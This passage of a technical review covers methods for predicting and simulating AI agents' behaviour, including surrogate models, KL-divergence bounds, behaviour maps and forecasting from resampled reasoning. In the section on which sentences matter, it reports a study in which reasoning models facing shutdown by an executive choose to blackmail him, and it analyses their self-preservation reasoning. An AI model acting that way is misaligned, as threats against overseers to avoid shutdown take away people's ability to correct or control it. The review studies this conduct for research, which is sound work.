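The design of the game makes this easy. If the opponent plays rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each, Copy-Last ends up with the same frequencies, and the list of candidates includes a statistical player with exactly these probabilities. A model that mistakes Copy-Last for this player gets the frequencies right, but its moves follow the copying rule only by chance, in 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25², or 37.5%, of rounds. Against any statistical opponent, Copy-Last, Win-Last and Lose-Last each have the same frequencies as one of the statistical candidates.

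That is more than the 33.3% expected from uniform guessing. Overlap is also above chance in games where the model names the wrong player, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that models often pick a player with a similar rule. Some of this overlap may come from matching frequencies alone.

A model can also follow a player's rule correctly and still get the frequencies of the player's moves wrong, because these depend on the situations that the simulation produces as well as on the rule. If the model's invented opponent plays rock too often, a perfectly simulated Copy-Last will too. In the experiments with harder rules, the error in the frequencies could grow over the run while rule-following stayed stable.

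### Rules that look further back

Only DeepSeek Reasoner, the best model in the main experiment, was tested on the harder rules. Some of these rules depend on both players' last moves. For example, if one played rock and the other paper, the Markov player plays the missing move, scissors. Others depend on whether a move is missing from the last two rounds.

The imitation got worse when it required looking back two rounds, but not when it required watching both players. Strict match fell, although rule overlap remained relatively high and the model still usually named the player correctly. Occasional errors spread across many windows would have this effect, because a single error makes a whole window fail strict match.

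In a follow-up experiment without a game, the models continued a sequence of the letters A, B and C in which each letter's probability depended on the previous one, two, four or eight letters. To check whether a model used this dependence, the researchers calculated how much more probable its continuation was under the true process than under plain letter frequencies. This gain was often positive when each letter depended on the previous one to four letters, but it dropped sharply for most models at eight.

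Part of the difficulty is a lack of examples. Three letters can form 6,561 sequences of eight, and the longest record the models saw had 2,048 letters, so it could not include most of them. But a simple counting program, which used shorter sequences when a long one was new, did better on the same records. Giving the models the full table of probabilities didn't reliably help, so they had trouble applying the rule as well as finding it.

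Longer records of the game didn't improve recognition. When the record grew from 100 to 1,000 rounds, the share of Markov players that GPT-4.1 identified fell from 70% to 42%. A program that calculated which candidate made the record most probable identified every player at every record length. Someone who builds a surrogate by giving a language model an agent's history can't assume that more history will make the surrogate more faithful.

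### Simulated customers, office workers and students

People follow no known rule, so a simulation of a person must be judged by some other standard. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At three points in each of 374 conversations, a language model read the real conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message. Another model rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

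The simulated messages overstated customers' interest by 0.40 points on average for those who never bought and by 0.09 for those who did. For non-buyers, the error rose from 0.25 at the first measurement to 0.43 and then 0.50. The simulator's own mistakes can't accumulate under teacher forcing, although Chen describes this as an accumulating failure. The real non-buyers were losing interest, and the simulated messages did not match that decline.

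Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested changed the errors to +0.10 for non-buyers and −0.19 for buyers. Even a perfect simulator would show a gap between the two groups, so the gap doesn't prove, as Chen thinks it does, that the simulator can't tell who will leave. Suppose that half of a group of similar customers refuse and don't buy, while the other half ask about the price and buy. A simulator that refuses half the time and asks about the price half the time will seem too interested compared with the non-buyers and not interested enough compared with the buyers. The average error, weighted by the real shares of non-buyers (72%) and buyers (28%), fell from +0.31 before the instruction to +0.02 after it, so the instruction may have worked better than Chen concludes.

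Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, tested free-running simulations of a whole working day. They recorded an office for 43 hours and had language-model agents simulate five of its workers by choosing among six activities, such as using a computer or having a meal. They measured the error in how the simulated workers divided their time with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

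Simulators given a written description of the person, or no description, scored between 0.19 and 0.24. Simulators that used statistics from the recordings scored 0.010. But on days left out of those statistics, they scored 0.071 to 0.075, which was no better than the 0.065 scored by a plain average of the worker's other days.

The simulators also switched activities 32 to 38 times too often, when a real day had about 27 switches, and the days they produced were too similar. They matched the frequencies but not the sequence, much like the statistical twins in rock-paper-scissors.

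Most of the error in this study was present from the start of the day, rather than growing steadily. Between 9 and 11 a.m., the simulator with no description had a divergence 0.42 higher than that of the best statistical method. The difference fell to 0.34 in the next two hours and to 0.12 in each of the last two periods.

The clearest decay with length came from conversations with a simulated student. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), four language models played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Every four turns, language-model judges rated the symptoms the student showed on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 after four turns to 7.6 after 28. It dropped roughly 8 points between the first two ratings, then about 2.4 points per rating.

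Repeating the description or reminding the model of it slowed the later decline by 22% to 38%. Instructions that named the behaviours the model was showing too little or too much slowed the decline by 87%. There was no real student for comparison, and a real one might also show fewer symptoms as the conversation moves on, so the scores measure drift from the model's own early behaviour.

*Drift No More?* (2025) used a different measure. It compared the word probabilities of small models playing customers with those of GPT-4.1 in the same role, and found that the difference levelled off. Leins and colleagues suggest that in conversations about a task, the other speaker's requests may repeat cues about the goal, whereas the later messages in the student conversations did not explicitly restate the assigned persona.

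## Comparing agents by their action probabilities without running them

If an agent acts at random, counting matched actions can favour the wrong surrogate, as in the earlier example of an agent that picks one action with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. Comparing the probabilities themselves avoids this problem.

The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the agent takes action a with probability p(a) and the surrogate takes it with probability q(a), then

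KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)).

The divergence is measured in nats and is zero only if the surrogate gives every action the same probability as the agent does. A surrogate that gives the two actions probabilities of 0.74 and 0.26 has a divergence of about 0.01 nats from the agent. A surrogate that always predicts the more common action has an infinite divergence, because it gives zero probability to an action the agent sometimes takes. Most decision trees have the same problem, so this measure suits surrogates that spread their probability over several actions.

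### From single steps to whole runs

*Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura et al., 2026) compares language-model agents by their trajectory KL, the KL divergence between two agents' distributions over whole runs. Let the history h_t be the task and everything the agent has seen and done before step t. Agent i takes action a_t with probability π_i(a_t | h_t). The probability of a whole run is the product of these action probabilities and the probabilities of the environment's responses.

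If two agents i and j face the same environment, its probabilities cancel when we divide one agent's probability of a run by the other's. This leaves

ln(P_i(run)/P_j(run)) = Σ ln(π_i(a_t | h_t)/π_j(a_t | h_t)).

The trajectory KL is the average of this sum over the runs that agent i produces. At any given history, agent i draws its action from π_i, so the average of that step's term is the per-step KL at that history. Therefore

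KL(P_i‖P_j) = E_i[Σ KL(π_i(· | h_t)‖π_j(· | h_t))],

where E_i is an average over the histories that agent i visits when it runs. This is the chain rule for KL.

If i is the agent and j is the surrogate, the histories are the agent's true ones. A teacher-forced test can therefore estimate the trajectory KL without running the surrogate, if it records action probabilities instead of counting matching actions.

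The divergence between an agent and its copy depends on which comes first. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, show that ordinary copying, which trains on the agent's own states, minimises the divergence with the agent first. With the copy first, the average runs over states that the copy visits, so someone has to ask the agent what it would do there. Suppose a driver passes a tree on the left or the right with equal chance, and the copy's steering can only follow a single bell curve. Neither order then gives a good forecast of the driver. With the agent first, the best copy covers both sides and often hits the tree, while with the copy first, it always passes on the same side.

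### What a small divergence guarantees

Pinsker's inequality converts a KL divergence into a limit on the total variation distance (TV):

TV ≤ √(KL/2).

For whole runs, TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two agents give to any event, such as finishing the task or deleting a certain file. If the surrogate diverges from the agent by k nats per step on average, TV after T steps is at most √(kT/2). *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) recommends the less well-known Bretagnolle–Huber bound, √(1 − e^(−kT)), which always stays below 1. With k = 0.01, the two bounds are as follows:

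| Steps | Trajectory KL | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 500 | 5 | no limit | 0.997 |

At 50 steps, if the agent finishes a task 90% of the time, the surrogate must finish it at least 40% of the time. From 200 steps on, Pinsker's limit is at least 1, which any two agents satisfy, so it gives no information. The other limit still rules out a little.

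Solving for T gives a guaranteed horizon of 2δ²/k steps, where δ is the largest difference we accept. With k = 0.01, the horizon is 50 steps for δ = 0.5 but 2 steps for δ = 0.1. To guarantee a difference of at most 10 percentage points over 200 steps, the surrogate would need a divergence of no more than 0.0001 nats per step.

A small KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the error in the probabilities, so reducing that error makes the guaranteed horizon much longer. For example, a surrogate that gives the common action 0.77 instead of 0.74 has half the error and about a quarter of the divergence. At δ = 0.5, its guaranteed horizon rises from about 50 steps to about 190.

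These limits cover the worst case over every possible event. Suppose the agent takes the common action with probability 0.8 at every step, and the surrogate takes it with probability 0.74. Over 50 steps, they differ most in how often the action comes up at least 39 times. This happens in about 71% of the agent's runs and 32% of the surrogate's, a difference of 39 points. But the probability of the action at step 50 alone still differs by only 6 points. A surrogate can therefore remain useful for a particular question long after the guarantee has run out.

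### Histories from other agents' runs

The guarantee depends on whose histories go into the average. Suppose an agent and its surrogate both go through a red door 90% of the time and a blue door 10% of the time. Behind the red door they act identically, but behind the blue door they diverge by 1 nat per step. If all the recorded runs go through the red door, the measured divergence is zero. But if the agent takes 49 more steps after the door, the true trajectory KL is 0.1 × 49 = 4.9 nats, far beyond the point where Pinsker's bound becomes useless.

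*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how soon recorded histories stop applying to another agent. It took runs by Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B on SWE-bench Verified and restarted them from 30% and 70% of the way through, in a rebuilt copy of the environment. Either the same model or the other one then took over.

After early restarts, the first action differed from the recorded one in 74% of cases when the larger model took over and in 77% when the smaller one did. When the same model continued, its first action differed in 6% of cases for the larger model and 35% for the smaller. After an early swap, the new model matched only 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps before first differing, compared with 34% to 39% after a late swap.

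Gonuguntla also tried to predict the result of each swap from the recorded result of the model that took over. In five cases, either the prediction or the real result was a success, and the prediction was wrong in all five. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of them. These small models solved at most 3% of the tasks, so there is little evidence about outcomes, but the differences in actions don't depend on whether the agents succeed.

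In principle, we can correct for the mismatch by weighting each recorded run by how much more likely the new agent is to produce it. Gonuguntla points out that this becomes unreliable over long runs, because the weight is a product of one ratio per step. If we use the surrogate's runs to study the agent in the 0.8 and 0.74 example, then after 50 steps, 1,000 weighted runs give about as much information as 400 runs of the agent itself. After 500 steps, they give less than a single run of the agent.

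### How an Agent Behavior Map works

Measuring the trajectory KL between every pair of agents in a large group requires running every agent and having every other agent score its runs. Fujikawa and colleagues wanted to avoid this by scoring all the agents on one shared set of recorded runs. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) had introduced this approach for fixed texts, and *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) extended it to answers to prompts.

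1. Collect recorded runs from any source.
2. At each recorded step, give the agent the history so far, arranged by its own scaffold, and read off the logarithm of the probability it gives to the recorded action. The agent doesn't act.
3. Put these numbers in a list and subtract the list's average from each.
4. Compare two agents by the distance D between their lists, where D² is the average squared difference per step.

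The subtraction in step 3, called centring, removes an agent's overall level of confidence. What remains is which actions the agent finds more or less natural than usual. The estimate of the trajectory KL is then

(average run length/2) × D².

This works for similar agents because their KL divergence is close to half the average squared difference in log-probability. If one agent picks the first of two actions with probability 0.8 and the other picks it with probability 0.74, half the average squared difference is 0.0093 and the true KL divergence is 0.0099.

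Fujikawa and colleagues also tested a trajectory version, which adds up the log-probabilities over each run before centring and squaring. This can greatly inflate the estimate. Suppose all runs last 20 steps, and two agents' log-probabilities differ by +0.1 at every step in half the runs and by −0.1 at every step in the other half. The step version gives 20/2 × 0.1² = 0.1 nats, while the trajectory version gives ½ × (20 × 0.1)² = 2 nats.

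### The price of shared histories

Fujikawa and colleagues prove a bound on the error of these estimates. The bound holds if the two agents' log-probabilities for any action differ by at most ε, the total variation distance between each agent's own runs and the recorded ones is at most λ, and no run lasts more than T_max steps.

The error from using the wrong histories is easy to derive. The sum of squared differences over a run lies between 0 and T_max × ε². Averaging it over the recorded runs instead of the agent's own runs can change the result by at most λ times that range. Since the estimate uses half the sum, the error is at most

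½ × λ × T_max × ε².

With ε = 0.1, λ = 0.2 and T_max = 50, this is 0.05 nats. Under these assumptions, the true trajectory KL can't exceed ½ × T_max × ε², or 0.25 nats, so the mismatch could be a fifth of the largest possible KL. In the trajectory version, T_max is squared and the limit is 2.5 nats, ten times that maximum.

The mismatch term grows in proportion to the length of the runs. The KL can too, so the relative error need not rise if λ stays the same. But λ also tends to rise, because two agents that differ at each step usually produce runs that are easier to tell apart as the runs get longer. If λ reaches 1, the possible error is as large as the largest possible KL, so the guarantee gives no useful information.

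The full limit also includes terms for the squared approximation, centring, and the sampling error from using a finite number of recorded runs. Collecting more runs reduces only the sampling error.

### The right order and the wrong size

For a direct test, Fujikawa and colleagues ran eight models on 988 tasks in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The runs averaged 23.8 steps. Every model scored every run, which gave the true trajectory KL for all 28 pairs, averaged over both orders of each pair. The combined runs also served as the shared record for the map.

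| | Step version | Trajectory version |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the true KL (Spearman) | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Ordinary correlation (Pearson) | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Median overestimate | 7.5 times | 74 times |
| Typical error (root mean square) | 2,056 nats | 29,792 nats |

The step version ranked the pairs almost perfectly, but its estimates were about 7.5 times too high. The overestimate was about the same with 100 recorded runs as with 3,200, so more data would not fix it. When the recorded runs came from only two of the models and the scoring also differed slightly, the rank correlation fell to 0.88.

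These models are too different for the guarantee to apply. With a 7.5-fold overestimate, an error of 2,056 nats corresponds to a true divergence of roughly 300 nats. Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound once the divergence reaches 2 nats.

Actions that neither agent would normally take are one likely cause of the overestimate. Suppose one agent gives such an action a probability of one in a thousand and another gives it one in a billion. The log-probabilities differ by 13.8, but the first agent takes the action so rarely that it contributes only about 0.014 nats per step to the true KL. If the action makes up 1% of the recorded steps because a third agent takes it more often, it adds about 0.95 nats per step to the estimate (before centring).

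An overestimate of this size would make a horizon look much too short. If the true divergence were 0.01 nats per step, the step version would estimate 0.075, and a 50-step horizon would shrink to less than 7 steps. The estimate can also be too low. In the two-door example, it is zero, while the true value is 4.9 nats.

Fujikawa and colleagues then placed 100 open models on a map made from 500 ALFWorld runs by two of those models. They predicted each model's success rate from its position and the success rates of the other 99, and compared this prediction with one based on the model's size. The table gives the correlation between predicted and real success rates when the map-based prediction uses either the nearest models or a linear regression on the map's coordinates.

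| Tasks | Size alone | Map, nearest models | Map, regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| TextWorld (text games) | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| BFCL (calling functions) | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| MiniWoB++ (web pages) | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

On new ALFWorld tasks, the nearest-model predictions had a typical error of 9 percentage points. This is good, since the real success rates came from single runs of 50 tasks and would vary by several points if repeated. The map was also clearly a better predictor than model size on BFCL, but its small lead on TextWorld may be due to chance, and it did not beat size on MiniWoB++. Household chores may require few of the choices that matter on web pages. If so, scores on recorded chores would be of little help in predicting those choices.

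Models close together on the map also acted alike. On ALFWorld, a model's action sequences were 0.88 standard deviations more similar to those of its five nearest neighbours than to those of other models. The figure was 0.40 for the five models closest in size and 0.65 for the five with the closest success rates. In the other environments, neighbours on the map were about as similar as models with the same success rate. The similarity faded by about the 30th neighbour, and Fujikawa and colleagues conclude that the map shows "who is similar to whom, not by how much".

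The map could therefore help someone choose which of several small models to use in place of a large one, but its distances can't be converted into a number of steps for which to trust the small model. The map also requires the probability each model gives to a chosen action, which many commercial providers don't supply.

Changing an agent's scaffold also moves the agent on the map. Fujikawa and colleagues tested whether the separate shifts from two components, such as planning and a search of past steps, sum to the shift from adding both. On customer-service tasks, the predicted and measured shifts pointed in similar directions, with a median cosine of 0.90 (1 would mean identical directions). On ALFWorld, the cosine was 0.63, and the typical error was about as large as the shift itself. Predictions for unscored scaffolds are therefore much more reliable in some settings than in others.

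### Predicting an agent in new conditions

All of these comparisons assume that the environment stays the same. If it changes, the agent may reach new histories, and a surrogate with a trajectory KL of zero in the old environment may be wrong in the new one. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much of an agent's behaviour in a new environment can be predicted from its observed behaviour.

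They assume the agent has an internal model of cause and effect and picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also make an assumption they call grounding, which is that the model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment. An observer sees the situations, decisions and resulting utility in that environment, but not the internal model.

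One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. A blood-pressure variable Z equals 1 for 40% of patients. Among these patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. Among the other 60%, each treatment works a third of the time. Overall, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the AI prescribes treatment 1.

Now every patient also takes a drug that sets Z to 1. The patients who used to have Z = 0 may respond differently from those who had Z = 1 all along, so treatment 1 may not be the better choice, even though it seems to be. Bellot and colleagues give two internal models that fit the observations equally well. In one, treatment 1 now works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%, so the AI would switch to treatment 0.

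A range of beliefs is possible because 60% of patients have never been observed with Z = 1. Treatment 1 works for the original 40% and for anywhere between none and all of the rest, so its success rate lies between 0.4 and 1. For treatment 0, the range is 0.2 to 0.8. The AI's expected gain from choosing treatment 1 over treatment 0 could therefore range from −0.4 to +0.8.

We can rule out a decision only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative. When success is all or nothing and the AI has no other information about the patient, we can rule out decision d* if, for some other decision d,

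P_d(Z = z, success) > P_d*(Z = z, success) + 1 − P_d*(Z = z),

where z is the new fixed value and the probabilities come from the training environment. In the example this would require 0.4 > 0.2 + 0.6, which is false. If Z had equalled 1 for more than two thirds of patients, with the same success rates among them, the condition would hold and the AI's choice would be certain. Bellot and colleagues prove that the condition is exact. Whenever it fails for every alternative, some internal model fits all the observations and makes d* the best choice.

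Observing the agent in several environments can narrow the range, while knowing less about the change or making weaker assumptions about the agent widens it. If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not how, no amount of past behaviour can rule out any decision. If the agent's beliefs about the training environment may be off by a TV of 0.1, the range in the example grows from between −0.4 and +0.8 to between −0.55 and +0.88. If the agent pursues a goal with no known relation to the recorded utility, its behaviour gives no information about what it will do under new conditions.

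These are limits on what can be known for certain, so they allow for internal models that nobody would consider likely. Someone who knows how the variables influence each other can narrow the range, and someone with good reasons to favour certain models can often make a sensible guess. A surrogate's past accuracy isn't a reason to favour its model if the competing models all predict the same past behaviour.

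The theorem covers a single decision, so it doesn't give a horizon. An agent can also create new conditions through its own actions, such as by installing software it has never used. If this happens at step 20, a perfect record over the first 19 steps may not be enough to predict what the agent will do next.

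## Forecasting where a reasoning model will end up

People who use a language model often want to know only which answer it will reach, or whether an agent will finish its task. They can try to forecast this result without predicting the steps that lead to it. One way is to run the model many times from the same point partway through its reasoning and count how often it reaches each answer. Another is to train a second network to make the forecast.

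### Continuing the same reasoning many times

Resampling keeps the first part of a chain of reasoning, deletes the rest, and has the model write a new ending many times. The share of endings with each answer is the forecast, as in a weather ensemble. But a weather ensemble comes from an imperfect model of the atmosphere, while here the agent itself produces every member. The only error comes from the limited number of samples. For an answer with a 50% chance, the typical error with S continuations is

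√(0.5 × 0.5/S),

or 9 percentage points with 30 continuations and 5 with 100.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues used this method to find the tokens that decide GPT-3.5's answers on seven kinds of tasks.

1. The model writes one answer, always picking the most likely token.
2. At each position, the researchers list the tokens that had at least a 5% chance.
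3. The model writes 30 continuations from each of these tokens.
4. A second model extracts the final answer from each continuation.
5. The researchers combine the answers into one distribution per position, weighted by probability.

They then measured each distribution's distance from the first and used a statistical test to find sudden changes in it. In one example, the question depended on which American actress was born on 19 June 1972. Until token 34, the most common answer among the continuations was Robin Tunney, which was correct. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", and from then on nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. Other forks were harder to guess. In a maths problem, the most common answer was $3,528 after an opening bracket but $504 after the word "by".

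The test detected at least one sudden change in 63% of questions about joining the last letters of names, 43% of general-knowledge questions and none of the questions about tracking coin flips. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance of generating a whole answer without sampling a token that would greatly change the likely outcome. This chance averaged 13% to 33%, depending on the task. These figures are based on about 30 questions per task, because analysing a single answer took about a million tokens.

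With 30 samples, a small fork is hard to tell from noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) therefore drew 200 samples at each point for 100 multiple-choice questions, and 1,000 for two of them, using two 8-billion-parameter models. Most of the noise disappeared, at almost exactly the rate the formula predicts, but a few sharp changes remained. Since the distribution barely changes between forks, they could pool samples from neighbouring positions. With 30 samples at every fourth token, pooling was as accurate as drawing 3.3 times as many samples, though it didn't help at the largest forks.

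Even the best possible forecast can't reliably predict a model's answer before the model samples a token that strongly affects it. Suppose a model will answer A with 60% probability and B otherwise. The next token has a 55% chance of raising A's probability to 96% and a 45% chance of lowering it to 16%, which averages out to 60%. The best possible forecast is right 60% of the time before this token and 91% of the time after it.

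### Which sentences matter

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled reasoning sentence by sentence in a scenario where an AI assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down, and it has information it could use to blackmail him. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 chains of reasoning that led to blackmail and drew 100 continuations from each sentence. They measured a sentence's importance as the KL divergence between the distribution of outcomes when the model writes something different in its place and the distribution when the sentence stays.

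A model often returns to a deleted idea a few sentences later, which hides the idea's effect. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the chain of thought. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them changed the outcomes by a KL divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence that small can change the probability of blackmail by at most about four percentage points. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. So a sentence that sounds like the model's motive may be a poor guide to what it will do.

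Some influences build up gradually, without a fork, so a search for sudden changes would miss them. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. They selected 40 chains that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and moved the first few sentences of each into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no jump at any one sentence.

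### Training a forecaster on reruns

Resampling takes too much compute to use on every answer. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, 2026) did the resampling once, to create training data, then trained a network to predict the results from a single run. Its main target was OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model.

The first forecasting task is rerun consistency, the chance that another run on the same prompt gives the same answer. If c of n runs gave that answer, the correct forecast is

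(c − 1)/(n − 1).

With seven matching runs out of ten, this is 0.67. Averaged over all the runs, it equals the model's self-agreement on that prompt.

The second task is counterfactual sensitivity, which is how much the answer depends on each part of the prompt. The researchers removed one part at a time, ran the model ten more times and calculated

(share giving the answer before − share after)/(share before),

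counting negative values as zero. If removing a sentence cuts the share from 90% to 45%, its score is 0.5.

The prompts came from three datasets. FEVEROUS has factual claims to check against evidence from Wikipedia, RuleTaker has artificial logic problems, and TreeCut has maths word problems, some of which can't be solved.

Each forecaster starts as a copy of the target model, with new output layers that produce scores instead of text. To forecast rerun consistency, these layers combine information from the whole run into one number. Forecasting sensitivity requires a score for each part of the prompt, but a language model processes text from left to right, so its internal state at the prompt contains nothing about the reasoning that follows. Levy and colleagues solved this by adding a second copy of the prompt after the answer and taking the scores from there. They then trained the whole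 network, not just the new layers.

For comparison, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the same quantities from the same runs, each with the best of three prompts. The table gives rank correlations with the measured values, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Target model and task | Trained forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, sensitivity | 0.731 | 0.672 | 0.690 |
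| OLMo, rerun consistency | 0.571 | 0.305 | 0.308 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, sensitivity | 0.653 | 0.417 | 0.522 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, rerun consistency | 0.740 | 0.224 | 0.267 |

The forecaster won every overall comparison and used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. But its large lead on OLMo's rerun consistency comes mostly from the logic problems, where it scored 0.627 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.245. Claude scored slightly higher than the forecaster on FEVEROUS, 0.607 to 0.580. On TreeCut, the forecaster scored only 0.140 and the two larger models were close to zero. The forecaster had thousands of labelled examples of OLMo's behaviour, while GPT-5.4 and Claude had none, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would do with some examples.

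### What the forecaster depends on

Levy and colleagues retrained the OLMo forecaster with parts removed or changed.

| Version | Sensitivity | Rerun consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Full forecaster | 0.723 | 0.568 |
| Same design, random starting weights | 0.534 | 0.477 |
| OLMo's weights frozen, only the new layers trained | 0.245 | 0.475 |
| Without the reasoning | 0.714 | 0.316 |
| Prompt only | 0.567 | 0.348 |

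Fine-tuning the whole network and starting from OLMo's weights both improved the forecasts, especially for sensitivity. But each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

Levy and colleagues write that removing the reasoning substantially hurts both tasks. Their results support this for rerun consistency, but for sensitivity the correlation fell only from 0.723 to 0.714, so the sensitivity forecaster seems to rely almost entirely on the prompt and the answer.

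The network with random starting weights began with no knowledge of language, yet it scored well above GPT-5.4 and Claude at predicting rerun consistency. It may have learned simple cues, such as the length of the reasoning or which dataset the problem came from. If answers are more consistent on some datasets than on others, recognising the dataset is enough to get a positive correlation.

### One prediction instead of many steps

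A direct forecast doesn't build on earlier predictions, so errors can't accumulate from step to step. The networks that predicted physical systems 64 steps ahead in a single jump had the same advantage.

The forecaster, however, can predict only the quantities it was trained on. A simulated run of an agent can be checked for anything, such as which file the agent opens first or whether it sends an email. A forecast of rerun consistency includes none of this, and forecasting something else requires new labels, which can take many runs to produce. The average RuleTaker test problem had about 145 removable statements with usable labels, so at ten runs per statement, labeling one problem takes about 1,450 runs. When a direct forecast is wrong, there is also no predicted path to check for the mistake.

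The forecaster may fail to predict the same property on new datasets. After Levy and colleagues trained it on FEVEROUS and TreeCut, its predictions of rerun consistency on RuleTaker had a correlation of 0.005 with the measured values, no better than guessing. Further training on RuleTaker raised this to 0.438. Transfer worked better for sensitivity, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.65 on unfamiliar datasets before any further training.

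### Whether a forecast is an explanation

Levy and colleagues argue that people want explanations of AI systems largely to anticipate what the systems will do. They say their method "bypasses the explanation step" and produces the forecast directly. But one could call the sensitivity scores themselves an explanation, since they identify the parts of the prompt that the answer depends on, as many standard explanation methods aim to do.

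The objection is that something can predict an outcome without explaining it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm. The forecaster is a network with about 7 billion parameters, as hard to understand as the model it forecasts. If it gives a statement a score of 0.9, the user learns that removing the statement would probably change the answer, but not why, or whether the model used the statement sensibly.

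A good explanation should also help in situations that nobody has tested, and the result on RuleTaker suggests that the forecaster often won't. The forecaster is better described as a measuring instrument, though it can still be used to check explanations, because a claim that the model relied on a fact implies that removing the fact would change the answer. Resampling comes somewhat closer to an explanation, since it can locate the word at which an outcome was decided, but it doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 produced the name Mia Sara.

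### Accuracy at different distances

Levy and colleagues didn't test their forecaster at different distances or on agents that use tools. The forecaster always receives a finished run, so it predicts what other runs will do, not how a run in progress will end. The resampling in *Forking Fast* covered continuations of at most 400 tokens for one model and 1,536 for the other.

Resampling an agent that uses tools requires copying its environment as well as its text. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) did this at 1,036 decision points, trying each permitted type of action in a separate copy and letting the agent finish the task. *Let It Flow* (2025) restarted agents from intermediate points and attributed success on long tasks to a few "crucial forks". Neither paper shows how forecast accuracy changes with distance.

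Such curves do exist for forecasters that predict whether an agent's current run will fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, tested forecasts on 80,036 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent with three Llama models.

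| What the forecast uses | AUROC, all tasks mixed | AUROC, same model and task |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Only how often the model fails the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The last row comes from a forecast that uses nothing from the current run. It does best when all tasks are mixed, because it can distinguish hard tasks from easy ones but not two runs of the same task. The right-hand column is therefore the better measure of whether a forecast captures anything specific to a particular run. By that measure, the forecasts are barely better than guessing after two turns and improve slowly. The score also rose from 0.509 to 0.598 between turns 1 and 10 in a fixed group of runs, so short runs dropping out don't fully explain the improvement.

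For a stronger coding model on another set of tasks, SWE-rebench, the score stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from turn 2 to turn 20. Across 17 models in a third dataset, failures were generally harder to predict for the more capable ones.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, studied agents that research difficult questions on the web and found that a run's outcome became much easier to predict near the end. The best predictor was the confidence the agent stated at each step. Its average AUROC was at most 0.60 halfway through a run, still below 0.70 at 90%, and 0.85 at the end. Agents often abandoned one line of search for another, which made their earlier confidence irrelevant. On the BrowseComp benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch. The AUROC scores mix tasks, so some of the early signal may again reflect task difficulty.

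Measuring progress as a share of the run can also make a forecaster look better than it is, because nobody knows how long a run will be until it ends. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports AUROCs on SWE-agent of 0.657 after 10% of a run, 0.726 after 50% and 0.773 at the end. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt this method, it scored 0.630 a quarter of the way through a run but only 0.566 at a fixed turn, with about the same share of the run available to it.

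A low early score can mean that the forecaster is poor or that the outcome is still undecided. Resampling the agent at the same turns would distinguish the two, but none of these studies compares a trained forecaster with resampled outcomes in this way. By the end of a run, the agent has finished its code, so a low score is more likely to mean that the forecaster is poor. On SWE-rebench, a published forecaster called EarlyEval stayed below 0.58 on runs of the same task, even at the end.

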